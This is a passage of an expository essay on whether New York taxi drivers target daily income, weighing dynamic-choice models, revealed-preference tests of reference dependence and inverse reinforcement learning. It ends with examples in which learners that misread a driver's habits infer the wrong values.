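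Buchholz and colleagues looked for this effect in the electronic records. Their main sample has 27,830,861 trips from July 1 to September 3, 2012, though some calculations use other extracts from that year. They divided each fare by the time since the driver's previous drop-off, so that the search for a passenger counts as part of the trip. The table shows the resulting hourly earnings, adjusted for the driver, the time and the day of the week. The middle column covers trips from Manhattan to each place, and the last column covers the next trip if it returns to Manhattan.

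| Destination | Hourly earnings on the way there | Hourly earnings on the next trip |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | $40.32 | $40.32 |
| Brooklyn | $46.74 | $30.01 |
| Queens | $53.93 | $27.22 |
| Bronx | $57.06 | $20.85 |
| Newark Airport | $95.05 | $15.01 |

A driver who takes someone to the Bronx earns about $17 an hour more than usual on the way and about $19 an hour less afterward, so he has a good reason to stop if he is near the end of his shift.

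Thakral and Tô found nearly the opposite in the 2013 records. After they removed the effects of time and weather from hourly earnings, a driver who had recently earned more than expected tended to keep earning more. They concluded that high recent earnings are, if anything, a reason to keep working, so their estimates would understate how strongly drivers react to income. However, they do not list location among the controls for this calculation.

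Both findings can be right. Suppose nine out of ten unusually good hours are busy ones in Manhattan and are followed by earnings $2 an hour above average, while the tenth ends in Queens and is followed by earnings $13 an hour below average. On average, a good hour then predicts earnings 50 cents an hour above normal, but the one driver in ten who ends up in Queens still has a strong reason to go home. This pattern is plausible in New York, where more than 85 percent of trips start and end in Manhattan. Buchholz and colleagues also found a slight positive relationship over longer periods. Drivers who made about $32 more than expected in their first four hours made $1 more in the next four.

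The average therefore can't rule out that some drivers quit after a good fare because their prospects were poor. We need to know whether the drivers who quit are the ones whose good fares took them to bad places to find another.

### Separating money by where drivers earned it

Buchholz and colleagues tested this by repeating Thakral and Tô's regression on a quarter of the records for January to early September 2012. They ranked the city's 260 taxi zones by how much drivers earn after dropping someone off there, then split income into two parts, one from the better half of the zones and one from the worse half.

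First, Buchholz and colleagues changed which decisions they analyzed. Thakral and Tô had used trips that ended around 8.5 hours into the shift, holding constant earnings since the end of the eighth hour. Buchholz and colleagues argue that this distorts the estimates, because earnings in the eighth hour affect earnings in the minutes that follow. They used only trips that ended in the first ten minutes after the eighth hour. The elasticity of stopping with respect to income from the eighth hour fell from 1.06 to 0.11, while the figure for the seventh hour hardly changed. The table shows the estimates with the new window.

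| When the driver earned the money | All income | From zones with good prospects | From zones with poor prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh hour | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Eighth hour | 0.11 | −1.62 | 4.48 |

The eighth-hour results are hard to explain with an income target. A driver who only wants to reach $240 should treat a dollar earned in Manhattan the same as a dollar earned in Queens. But drivers were less likely to stop after earning more in good zones and much more likely to stop after earning more in poor ones.

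The seventh-hour results don't fit the foresight explanation, though. Earnings from zones with good prospects made drivers significantly more likely to quit, while money from zones with poor prospects had no clear effect. Buchholz and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared Manhattan and Brooklyn with the outer areas.

The figure of 4.48 is also puzzling because the regression already controls for the neighborhood of the driver's last drop-off. If two neoclassical drivers are in the same neighborhood with the same prospects, it shouldn't matter where they earned their money. Poor prospects can explain the result only if the control misses some of the variation in them, such as the difference between Queens at noon and at midnight. Many garages are also in Queens, which gives drivers another reason to stop there.

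### A driver who plans to the end of the shift

Buchholz and colleagues also built a model in which the driver works out his own prospects, rather than adding controls for them. When he goes home, his payoff is the day's earnings minus a cost of time that depends on the number of hours and its square. After each drop-off he knows how much he has earned, how long he has been out, which borough he is in and how profitable the day is on a five-step scale. If he continues, chance determines his next fare, how long it takes and where it ends, with probabilities that the researchers estimated from the records.

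They divided earnings into 20 bands of about $36 and time into 20 bands of about 47 minutes. With three locations, Manhattan, Brooklyn and Queens, this gives 1,200 possible states. They left out shifts with trips to the Bronx, Staten Island or Newark Airport because there were too few to estimate the probabilities. The excluded places include the two destinations with the worst prospects in the table above.

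To calculate the value of continuing, they worked backward. They assume that every driver stops by 15 hours, so his value at that point is simply his payoff. This gives the value of continuing just before 15 hours, which in turn gives the value at the step before that, back to the start of the shift. The probability that he stops is then

Pr(stop) = exp(u/σ) / (exp(u/σ) + exp(V/σ))

Here u is his payoff from stopping now and V is his expected payoff from continuing. The number σ, in dollars, sets how much his decision depends on unrecorded circumstances, such as a headache or a dinner invitation. If σ is $15, a driver whose continuation value is $7.50, like the one in Manhattan after six hours, stops with probability 0.38. In Queens, where it is −$7.50, he stops with probability 0.62.

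The researchers then estimated the cost of time and σ separately for eight combinations of driver type and shift, choosing the values that made drivers' actual decisions most probable. The estimates of σ range from about $12.50 to $19. When they quit, owner-drivers on weekday day shifts had an estimated time cost of $40.73 an hour and were earning $36.94 an hour, although the standard error of the time cost is almost $19.

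For some groups, the best-fitting solution had a constant cost of time and a very large σ, as if drivers quit mostly at random. These solutions didn't reproduce the hours at which drivers actually stop, so Buchholz and colleagues penalized large values of σ, using the smallest penalty that eliminated such solutions. Anyone fitting a model that can explain stopping by either erratic behavior or fatigue may have to steer the fit toward fatigue.

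They also assumed that a dollar is always worth one unit of utility. Setting the value at one only fixes the unit of measurement, and it lets them estimate σ separately from the cost of time. But assuming that the value stays the same however much the driver has earned rules out an income target, so they could not have found one in any data. Petterson describes a 2018 version of their paper that estimated drivers' utility more flexibly and concluded that both neoclassical and behavioral responses were present.

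### What drivers without targets look like

Buchholz and colleagues simulated about 69,000 shifts using a model in which drivers have no income targets. They then analyzed the shifts as if they were real records, to see whether researchers would mistake these drivers for income targeters.

Estimated with the instruments from the 1997 study, the simulated drivers' wage elasticity was −0.60. Yet when the researchers raised one driver's earnings by 10 percent in the model, he worked about 7 percent longer. The estimated elasticity is negative because drivers earn less per hour late in their shifts, partly as a result of the breaks discussed earlier. A negative elasticity therefore doesn't prove that drivers have targets. However, the same regression on the actual records for those months gave only −0.19, so the model exaggerates the size of the negative elasticity.

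The simulated drivers also seemed to react to recent income. With the adjusted window, the elasticity of stopping was 1.33 for money earned in the seventh hour and 0.14 for the eighth, close to the 1.14 and 0.11 in the actual records. But the simulation's standard errors are above 0.6, too large to confirm the gradual increase over the shift that Thakral and Tô reported. The controls listed for the simulated data cover the hour and the shift, but not the drop-off neighborhood. In the actual records, the seventh-hour effect came from zones with good prospects, whereas the model produces it in a different way.

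There is similar evidence from Uber drivers that planning ahead matters for these estimates. In *Reservation Wages and Workers’ Valuation of Job Flexibility*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2020) combined experiments with a dynamic model of the drivers. They got materially different estimates of how working hours respond to pay when they treated the drivers' problem as static.

### Comparing two drivers on the same corner

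Thakral and Tô studied 2013, after fares rose by about 18 percent, while Buchholz and colleagues mostly studied the months before the increase. Thakral and Tô controlled for 195 neighborhoods, but the driver in their structural model compares stopping with making only one more trip, so the controls have to account for everything after that trip. In Buchholz and colleagues' model, the driver plans the whole shift but distinguishes only three boroughs. Thakral and Tô's 2021 article cites a 2019 version of Buchholz and colleagues' paper for its method but doesn't answer the criticisms in the 2025 version.

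To separate the explanations, a researcher could compare drivers who have the same prospects but have earned different amounts so far. Buchholz and colleagues came close by finding about 1.14 million cases in which two drivers had worked the same number of minutes on the same day and dropped off passengers within a minute and 200 meters of each other. If drivers had income targets, the one who had earned more should usually have gone home first.

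An extra $26 was associated with a shift about four seconds shorter, and the 95 percent confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than about 18 seconds. By comparison, Thakral and Tô's estimate implies that an extra $26 would shorten the shift of a driver in his ninth hour by roughly two minutes, if the effect lasts for the rest of the shift.

This matched comparison is the best evidence against targets in the dispute, but its regression compares two different drivers without controlling for how long each usually works. Thakral and Tô's own estimate was practically zero until they added such a control. The comparison also counts earnings from the whole shift, although drivers with a slowly moving target would respond mainly to recent earnings.

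A better test would keep the matched pairs, adjust for each driver's usual stopping pattern, and check whether money earned in the last hour or two makes him more likely to stop right away. If the effect of recent earnings disappeared, that would count against Thakral and Tô's explanation. If it remained, poor prospects could no longer explain the effect, although tiredness from a hard hour's work still could.

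### A forward-looking driver with a target

Petterson's driver also plans ahead, but has Farber's kinked utility function and a hidden target that can move during the shift. The driver's state consists of his income in $25 steps, his time in one-hour steps, and the target. Petterson left out location, weather and rush hours, mainly because each additional variable multiplies the computing time.

| Model | How far ahead the driver looks | Location | Income target |
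|---|---|---|---|
| Thakral and Tô | One trip | 195 neighborhoods, as controls | Yes, slowly moving |
| Buchholz and colleagues | To the end of the shift | Three boroughs | No |
| Petterson | This shift and later ones | Not included | Yes, hidden |

Petterson estimated the kink parameter α at 0.956 for the randomly chosen driver in his simulations. Taken literally, this driver values a dollar below his target at 1.956 and a dollar above it at 0.044, about 44 times less. It's hard to believe that anyone cares so little about extra money. In a model without location, the driver who stops in Queens with $200 appears to have reached his target and lost interest in earning more. Some of the estimated kink may therefore reflect how drivers respond to places with few passengers.

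Buchholz and colleagues' model has the reverse problem, because it doesn't include an income target. If a driver goes home from Queens because he has reached his target, their model can explain the stop only by poor prospects, the cost of time or chance. With a model that included both a target and detailed locations, the records could support either explanation, but such a model would need far more computation.

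### Economists and computer scientists solving the same problem

These models belong to a field of economics called dynamic discrete choice, which studies how people choose among a few options over time when each choice affects later ones. O'Briant (2024) writes in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the field has developed largely apart from IRL, though both try to infer an agent's payoffs from observed choices.

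The standard method in economics comes from a 1987 study in which John Rust modeled decisions about when to replace the engines of city buses. His program guesses the payoffs, solves for the best plan given that guess, and calculates how probable the recorded choices would be. It then adjusts the guess and repeats until those choices are as probable as it can make them. Buchholz and colleagues used this method to estimate the cost of time in their model. In O'Briant's account of Ng and Russell's IRL algorithm, the program also guesses a reward function and solves for the best plan. It then simulates the agent and compares how often the simulated and real agents visit each state.

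O'Briant reports a 2021 result by Sanghvi and colleagues that Rust's method is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL when the payoff is a weighted sum of features. Buchholz and colleagues' payoff has this form, with money, hours and squared hours as the features. An IRL researcher who used the same states, probabilities and penalty on σ should therefore estimate the same cost of time.

Both fields have to explain why people don't always choose the option that the model rates best. Rust assumed that the agent knows about costs and benefits that the researcher can't see. The early IRL methods that O'Briant studied instead assume that something like wind sometimes pushes the agent in a random direction. In one of her settings, the agent takes the best action with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks at random from all the actions.

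Whether a model uses wind or Rust's shocks affects what an observer can learn. With wind of that strength, a driver who can stop or continue will continue 85 percent of the time when continuing is better, whether by $1 or by $50, so an observer can learn which option he prefers but not how strongly. With Rust's kind of shock and σ at $15, he continues 52 percent of the time when continuing is better by $1 and 97 percent when it is better by $50, so an observer can also infer the size of the difference from how often he continues. O'Briant shows that wind leaves the reward function only partly identified and that Rust's shocks solve this problem.

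The formula for the probability of stopping is the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1/σ, but the two fields often interpret its randomness differently. It can represent reasons only the driver knows, such as a headache that makes leaving early the right choice, or it can represent random errors that lose him money. The records are the same in both cases, so estimating σ precisely doesn't tell us how often drivers act against their own interests.

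Researchers in both fields want to estimate payoffs to predict behavior in new situations. Ng and Russell hoped that a car could infer what human drivers care about and then handle traffic it had never seen. Buchholz and colleagues used their estimates to compare an 18 percent raise for a single driver with an 18 percent increase in everyone's fares. Drivers' preferences were the same in both simulations, but the elasticity was 0.83 in the first and only 0.12 in the second. Higher fares bring out more cabs, put off passengers and make drivers search longer, so the two changes had different effects on what drivers could expect to earn.

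Such predictions depend on what the researcher assumes the driver believes. For the driver in Queens with $200 after six hours, going home is the better choice if he expects to lose more than 15 minutes before he is earning his usual $30 an hour again. If he expects to lose 30 minutes, he goes home because he is thinking ahead. If he expects to lose only 10, he gives up $2.50 by going home, and an observer needs a target, a habit or some unseen circumstance to explain why. He could also have ordinary values but a false belief, expecting to lose 30 minutes when the true figure is 10.

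Buchholz and colleagues assume that drivers know the actual probabilities. This may be reasonable for someone who has driven in the city for years, but the records show only what happened next to drivers who kept working, not what any driver expected. Even a driver who knows the probabilities may not use them to calculate the best plan. Buchholz and colleagues allow that a simple rule, such as going home after a big fare late in the day, might happen to match that plan. A driver who follows such a rule will look as if he is thinking ahead until the city changes and the rule no longer matches the best plan.

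## Checking whether the data could refute a reference-dependent model

Each model so far assumes a particular formula for the driver's utility. When such a model fits badly, either the driver has no target or the researcher chose the wrong formula. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Blow and Crawford (2026) assumed no formula and checked whether any sensible utility function could have produced a driver's record. They proved that if the targets can be anything, such a function always exists, so no record could refute the idea that the driver has targets.

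### Two shifts that contradict each other

Revealed-preference tests check whether choices contradict each other. Suppose a driver waits two hours for passengers on Monday and earns $32 for each hour with a passenger. On Tuesday he waits three hours and earns $40 for each hour with a passenger. Blow and Crawford treat each day's waiting time as fixed, so any further hour of work is an hour with a passenger. The table shows what he could earn.

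| Length of shift | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Six hours | $128 | $120 |
| Eight hours | $192 | $200 |

The driver worked eight hours for $192 on Monday and six hours for $120 on Tuesday. Assume he prefers more pay for the same hours. On Monday he turned down six hours for $128, so he must prefer eight hours for $192 to six hours for $120. On Tuesday he turned down eight hours for $200, so he must prefer six hours for $120 to eight hours for $192. No single ranking of shifts allows both preferences.

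The general rule treats free time as a good whose price is the day's hourly earnings. If p₁ stands for the prices on day 1 and x₁ for the free time and income the driver chose, then x₁ is revealed preferred to x₂ when

p₁·x₁ ≥ p₁·x₂

which means that he could have afforded x₂ on day 1. The preference is strict if x₂ would have cost less. In the example, each day's choice would have been $8 cheaper on the other day. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids any chain of choices in which each is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. With only two goods, a researcher just has to compare pairs of days.

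In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a record satisfies GARP, there is a continuous, increasing utility function for which every choice was the best the person could afford, so no further test could rule out such a function. The function has to be increasing, meaning that more is better, because someone who is indifferent between everything could have made any choices at all, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

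A contradiction between a driver's choices is evidence against the neoclassical model, but the test is lenient. A driver who always goes home at exactly $240 passes it, because on a bad day he can't make $240 in the short shift that was enough on a good day. His choices therefore never contradict each other, and some neoclassical utility function fits them, although its income effects would be implausibly large. This holds whether he cares about the $240 or stops there out of a habit that serves him badly. Passing the test therefore isn't evidence against a fixed target.

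### Fitting any record with movable targets

If the target can change from day to day, even the contradiction between Monday and Tuesday disappears. Suppose that on Wednesday the driver earns $36 an hour and works seven hours. Suppose also that he values an hour of free time at $42 if it makes up a shortfall from his target and at $30 if it goes beyond the target. Each day's target is set at the hours he actually worked. The table shows how much better or worse off he would have been with a different shift.

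| Day | Hourly earnings | Target and hours worked | One hour less | One hour more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $32 | 8 | −$2 | −$10 |
| Tuesday | $40 | 6 | −$10 | −$2 |
| Wednesday | $36 | 7 | −$6 | −$6 |

On Monday, for example, going home an hour earlier would cost him $32 and give him free time worth $30. Staying an hour longer would earn him $32 and take away free time worth $42. Each shift was the best one available, so he never made a mistake.

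The explanation would fit any other hours equally well. If he had worked twelve hours on Monday and four on Tuesday, we could move the targets to twelve and four, and the last two columns would stay the same. So, like the rule-follower's adjustable target, the explanation gives no prediction for Thursday.

This is a simplified version of the argument for Blow and Crawford's first proposition. They give the driver a target for each good, set both equal to what he chose that day, and take the values of gains and losses from the lowest and highest prices in the data. They show that reference-dependent preferences can fit any record unless we can predict the targets from the available data. The driver in the example doesn't need unusual tastes. His losses weigh only 1.4 times as much as his gains, which is less than either of the weights in Crawford and Meng's best-fitting model.

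Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, proved a similar result for choices of any kind. A parallel theorem covers planners and reward functions. Freeman's proof gives each option a value of 1 when it is the reference point and 0 otherwise. A skeptic could object that no real person has such values, since someone who did wouldn't prefer more money to less. Blow and Crawford's version is harder to dismiss because their driver always prefers more money and more free time.

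Freeman also showed that data can again refute the theory if the reference point has to be what the person rationally expects to choose. If a driver would choose an eight-hour shift over a six-hour one, and also over a ten-hour one, the theory implies that he must be willing to choose eight hours when all three are available, whatever the details of his utility function.

The data could also have refuted the hidden-target model that Farber fitted in 2008, but only because he assumed that each driver's targets vary around a single average. Blow and Crawford suspect that estimates from such models depend as much on assumptions like this one as on whether drivers have targets, and that this may be why his estimated targets were unstable.

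A researcher can also limit in advance how loss-averse the driver may be. The utility function in the example fits his choices only if the weight of a loss relative to a gain is at least the ratio of his highest hourly earnings to his lowest. That ratio is 1.25 for these three days. If his earnings had ranged from $20 to $60 an hour, it would be 3, and a researcher who had ruled out weights above 2.5 would have to reject the function.

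Committing to plausible parameter values can make a theory much easier to refute. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, found that the formulas of prospect theory and two rival theories of how people value gambles ruled out little conceivable behavior on their own. Restricting the parameters to values that earlier studies made plausible ruled out most of the rest. When Einsiedler drew parameters from those earlier values instead of fitting them to the new data, prospect theory kept 66 percent of its predictive success, while a rival called disappointment aversion kept 3 percent.

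### Known targets and constant sensitivity

Crawford and Meng avoided movable targets by calculating each shift's target as the average of the driver's other shifts. Blow and Crawford's second proposition shows that this isn't enough if the driver's preferences can change in any way when his target changes. Two shifts can then contradict each other only if they have exactly the same target. The target is slightly different for almost every shift, so almost any record would fit the model.

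For example, suppose a driver's target was nine hours on Monday and ten on Tuesday. A researcher could say that the driver likes long shifts when his target is nine hours and short ones when it is ten. The general idea of reference dependence allows this, although the preferences may have to change abruptly between nearly identical targets.

Blow and Crawford rule it out by assuming constant sensitivity. A driver with targets for income and hours can be above or below each of them, which makes four possible situations. Constant sensitivity means that as long as two shifts fall in the same situation, his ranking of them doesn't depend on exactly where the targets are. If he prefers seven hours for $200 to eight hours for $225 when his targets are six hours and $240, he must still prefer it when they are six and a half hours and $260, because both shifts are still above the hours target and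 below the income target. If his income target fell to $210, only the first shift would be below it, and his ranking could change.

The next table applies this to Monday and Tuesday, assuming the driver has a target only for hours. The last two columns show whether some reference-dependent utility function fits his choices.

| Monday's target | Tuesday's target | Without constant sensitivity | With constant sensitivity |
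|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 10 hours | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| 9 hours | 5 hours | Fits | Fits |
| 7 hours | 7 hours | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |

In the first row, the six-hour and eight-hour shifts are below both targets, so constant sensitivity requires him to rank the two shifts the same way on both days, and he didn't. In the last row, the targets are identical, so his preferences are the same on both days and the contradiction remains under either assumption.

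The second row fits because he stopped short of his target on Monday and went past it on Tuesday. Suppose another hour of work normally costs him $4 for each hour he has already worked, and that this cost is two thirds higher once he passes his target. On Monday he stops after eight hours, when the cost reaches his hourly earnings of $32. On Tuesday he passes his target after five hours and stops after six, when the cost reaches his hourly earnings of $40. Loss aversion therefore explains a pair of choices that no neoclassical driver would make.

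Constant sensitivity makes the theory testable because a researcher who knows the targets can sort the shifts into the four situations without knowing the driver's tastes. The shifts in each situation must then satisfy GARP. The driver must also never have preferred an available shift in another situation to the one he worked. Blow and Crawford prove that a loss-averse driver always meets this second condition.

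Farber's kinked function satisfies this assumption, since a dollar is worth 1 + α whether the driver is $10 or $100 short. But Kahneman and Tversky, who invented the theory, thought that people become less sensitive to changes further from the reference point, so that an increase in the shortfall from $10 to $20 matters more than one from $110 to $120. According to Blow and Crawford, assuming this pattern without a specific formula isn't enough to make the theory refutable. A researcher who wants to test reference dependence without a formula therefore has to give up this pattern.

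### Subtracting the success that chance would give

Even a refutable model may be easy to satisfy. Beatty and Crawford (2010), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand*, warn that when choices pass a revealed-preference test, it may be a triumph for the theory or a sign that almost anything would have passed. (This is Ian Crawford, a different economist.) They use a score proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten in 1991:

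score = fit − area

The fit is 1 if the choices satisfy the model exactly. The area is the probability that choices made at random would satisfy it. A score near 1 means the model ruled out most behavior and still fit the observed choices. A score near 0 means it did about as well as it would on random data, and a negative score means it did worse.

Two days are too few for a demanding test. If we picked the driver's hours at random on Monday and Tuesday, anywhere from the end of his waiting time up to 24 hours, he would satisfy GARP about 85 percent of the time. A driver who passed on those two days would score only 0.15. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) calculate a similar figure of 82 percent for another pair of crossing budget lines. The figure rises to about 95 percent when they add a third good, and they prove that it approaches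 100 percent as the number of goods grows. Describing a driver's day in more detail, for instance by treating free mornings and free evenings as separate goods, could therefore weaken the test.

The score also can't compare every pair of models. A formula with a few adjustable numbers can produce so small a share of all possible records that its area is zero. Einsiedler points out that Selten's score then treats every such formula as equally restrictive, even if some can come close to almost any behavior. The score suits Blow and Crawford's models because those models don't use specific formulas.

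### Scoring Farber's drivers

Blow and Crawford applied these methods to the 584 shifts on the trip sheets that Farber had collected from 21 drivers. They analyzed each driver separately because pooling drivers can create contradictions that are not present in any one driver's choices. This would happen in the example if one driver had worked the Monday shift and another the Tuesday shift.

Blow and Crawford first had to redefine the wage. If we divide income by all working time, including waits, the driver in the example makes $24 an hour on Monday and $20 on Tuesday. Monday then pays more for a shift of any length, so he could have had Tuesday's shift on Monday but not Monday's on Tuesday, and the contradiction disappears. The same happens for any two days. A driver who works no hours earns nothing on either day, and the better-paid day pays more for every other shift, so every driver would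 pass the test whatever he did. They instead divide income only by the time with passengers and treat waiting time as fixed, which gives budget lines that can cross.

They justify this by arguing that waiting time varies with factors such as the weather and is largely outside the driver's control. But a driver who stays out longer usually has to wait for more passengers, and Buchholz and colleagues found that these waits get longer as a shift goes on. Suppose the driver in the example would have spent one of two extra hours on Tuesday waiting. He would then have made $160 in eight hours instead of $200. That is less than he made in eight hours on Monday, so his choices would be consistent. Some of the contradictions in the real records may also involve shifts that drivers could not have worked.

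Only 7 of the 21 drivers satisfy the neoclassical condition, and they have between 6 and 19 shifts each. All 11 drivers with more than 19 shifts violate it. But the violations are small. Blow and Crawford report an efficiency index for each driver, which is 1 if his choices contain no contradictions and lower the more his budgets would have to shrink to remove them. The lowest value is 0.984, and the driver in the example would get about 0.99.

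Hardly anyone with a long record satisfies a model exactly, so Blow and Crawford measure fit by how close a driver's choices are to a set of choices that does. They tried targets based on either the average of the driver's other shifts or his previous shift. The table gives five drivers' scores for the neoclassical model and for models with targets for both hours and income.

| Driver | Shifts | Neoclassical | Targets from other shifts | Targets from the previous shift |
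|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.19 | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| 9 | 19 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 37 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 72 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The choices of drivers 11 and 9 both fit the neoclassical model exactly. Random choices would also fit it 58 percent of the time over driver 11's six shifts, but only about 1 percent of the time over driver 9's nineteen, so driver 9's choices are much better evidence for the model.

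Driver 18's zeros mean there is no result for him. For him and the six other drivers with the most shifts, Blow and Crawford generated up to 20,000 random records without finding one that satisfied either model. This left them no baseline for judging the real choices, so they set both scores to zero. These seven drivers account for 358 of the 584 shifts. The comparison therefore leaves out about 61 percent of the data, including the records that could have tested the models most severely.

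With targets based on other shifts, the reference-dependent model scores higher for six of the remaining fourteen drivers and the neoclassical model for eight. Those eight include the seven drivers who satisfy the neoclassical model exactly. The reference-dependent model was bound to score lower for these seven, because a more flexible model can't improve on a perfect fit. It scores higher for six of the other seven drivers, but that group excludes every driver whom the neoclassical model fits perfectly.

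Across all 21 drivers, the reference-dependent model scores 0.029 higher on average, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.080 to 0.138, so neither model is clearly better overall. Blow and Crawford could only approximate the reference-dependent scores, because their method may fail to find a suitable utility function even when one exists. In January 2026 they reported greater success for the reference-dependent model for "many drivers", but in the July version they more cautiously wrote "a significant fraction".

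Both models did better when Blow and Crawford stopped assuming, as all earlier researchers had, that a driver's enjoyment of an hour off doesn't depend on how much money he made that day. Crawford and Meng's estimates of loss aversion rely on this assumption, called additive separability, so they may be partly a result of the assumption being wrong.

Blow and Crawford conclude that hours targets matter more than income targets, but the records give only weak support for the importance of hours targets. When they based targets on other shifts, the model with only an hours target scored 0.051 above the neoclassical model on average, and the model with only an income target scored 0.010 below it. Neither difference is statistically significant, and without driver 1 the hours model's average advantage falls to about 0.003. When they based targets on the previous shift, the hours model did significantly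 worse than the neoclassical one, by 0.064, and also worse than the income model.

The differences between drivers are more striking. Driver 12's choices fit perfectly if his targets are averages of his other shifts, but his score is negative if his targets come from his previous shift. Driver 8's choices fit far better with targets from his previous shift. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between people in experiments on work and trading. They measured each person's attitude to gains and losses before testing theories of the reference point, and found evidence against the common assumption that everyone is loss-averse.

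Even if drivers differ this much, a researcher who gives each one the kind of target that suits him best after seeing the scores is again fitting the target to the choices. Blow and Crawford considered 18 ways of calculating targets, and a random record is more likely to satisfy at least one of 18 models than a single model chosen in advance. The area they subtract accounts for the flexibility of each model separately, but not for the freedom to choose among them. To test whether driver 8 aims for what he did on his previous shift, a researcher would need data on more of his shifts, and would have to choose that target before looking at them.

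## Inferring a reward function with the wrong model of the driver

A revealed-preference test can show that no utility function fits a driver's record. Most IRL programs can't produce that result because they assume a model of how drivers choose and return the reward function that fits best under it, even if the model is wrong.

### Two readings of a driver who stops at $240

Suppose a driver stops work each day once he has earned $240. He works 8.57 hours when he earns $28 an hour, 8 hours at $30 and 7.5 hours at $32. Two IRL programs, or learners, receive this record. Both assume he picks the best number of hours for the day's wage, with a random error of about 5 percent.

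The linear learner assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the driver, so the wage elasticity of his hours is 1/ν, where ν sets how fast his dislike of work grows during the day. The learner starts with four equally likely values of ν, each with θ set to match the driver's average hours, and updates their probabilities using Bayes' rule. The last column covers 30 days, ten at each wage.

| ν | Elasticity | Predicted hours at $28 | Predicted hours at $32 | Probability after 3 days | Probability after 30 days |
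|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.49 | 8.56 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 7.75 | 8.28 | 6% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 7.96 | 8.06 | 39% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 8.01 | 8.02 | 55% | 97% |

The driver's hours fall as the wage rises. No positive ν can produce this, so the learner picks the value that makes him respond least to the wage. With ν at 100, driving costs him about 4 cents an hour after 7.5 hours and more than $11,000 an hour after 8.5. These figures describe a man who wants to work eight hours a day whatever the wage. The learner treats the difference between his 8.57 hours at $28 and his 7.5 hours at $32 as chance, although he always works longer than predicted at the lower wage and less than predicted at the higher one.

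The flexible learner allows each extra dollar to be worth less than the one before:

U = Y^(1−γ)/(1−γ) − θh^(1+ν)/(1+ν)

Y is the day's income, and γ sets how fast the value of money falls as he earns more. Another hour brings in W dollars, each worth (Wh)^(−γ), and costs θh^ν in effort. Setting the two equal gives

h = (W^(1−γ)/θ)^(1/(ν+γ))

so his elasticity is (1−γ)/(ν+γ). It never quite reaches −1, but it gets closer as γ grows. With ν at 1, it is −0.82 when γ is 10 and −0.96 when γ is 50. The second value predicts his hours to within a minute and a half on all three days. After 30 days, the record is tens of millions of times more probable under this reward function than under the linear learner's favorite.

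With γ at 50, a dollar is worth only 13 percent as much to him when he has $250 as when he has $240. The flexible learner therefore infers that he needs $240 and is nearly indifferent to anything more.

### Planning his shifts after a fare rise

Suppose the driver is the rule-follower from the earlier examples, who has neoclassical values and stops at $240 out of habit. A fare rise increases his earnings to $36 an hour, and each learner plans his shifts using the reward function it inferred. The last column counts both money and effort.

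| | Hours | Income | Loss compared with his best shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shift by his own values | 9.6 | $346 | none |
| Linear learner's plan | 8.0 | $288 | $5 |
| Flexible learner's plan | 6.7 | $242 | $16 |
| What he does by himself | 6.7 | $240 | $16 |

The flexible learner predicts his behavior almost perfectly, even at a wage it has never seen, but gives him the worse plan because it treats his habit as a value. The linear learner does less harm only by luck, because eight hours is closer to what he would want. If he were loss-averse, he would choose 7.68 hours, and either plan would leave him only slightly worse off. The flexible learner would be right about a driver who owes $240 in rent and has no use for more money.

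Steinhardt and Evans make the same point about a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment were certain to work. A model in which he values smoking predicts his behavior correctly, but an assistant that acted on it would offer him cigarettes. They conclude that standard IRL algorithms would miss a person's true values even with unlimited data from random hypothetical situations.

In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, the wrong values eventually lead to wrong predictions. Someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99 percent of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about how the plan works would make it score lower than the first model. The first model fails badly only when a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that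 the person will keep doing the task. They suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function. For a cabdriver, these would include his hours on unusually good and bad days, when the loss-averse driver and the rule-follower behave differently.

### Mistaking procrastination for indifference

Steinhardt and Evans also ran IRL on a simulated procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. Working takes 1 unit of effort and earns her a later reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day she delays. She does the task on the last possible day, though if she chose perfectly she would do it on the first day or never.

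People do this if they discount hyperbolically, meaning that the weight they give a reward or an unpleasant task falls steeply over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. Suppose Alice counts anything d days away at 1/(1 + d) of its value. Doing the work is worth −1 to her, and a reward worth 5 arrives three days later. Working today is worth −1 + 5/4, or 0.25. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 5/5, or 0.5, so she puts it off. She makes the same calculation every day until the deadline, when she works because she would otherwise lose the reward.

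The first learner in the experiment wrongly assumed that Alice chooses optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it was very confident that R was less than 1, meaning the task wasn't worth her effort. Its confidence was highest just before she finally did the task. Its estimate of R then returned to about where it had started, because it now explained all nine days as the choices of a very erratic person. Another learner, given the same choices but allowing for hyperbolic discounting, never became confident that the task wasn't worth her effort.

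A taxi driver who means to work eight hours but keeps quitting after six would cause the same error. A learner that assumes he chooses optimally will conclude that he cares little about the money he would have earned in the last two hours.

### Which errors do no harm

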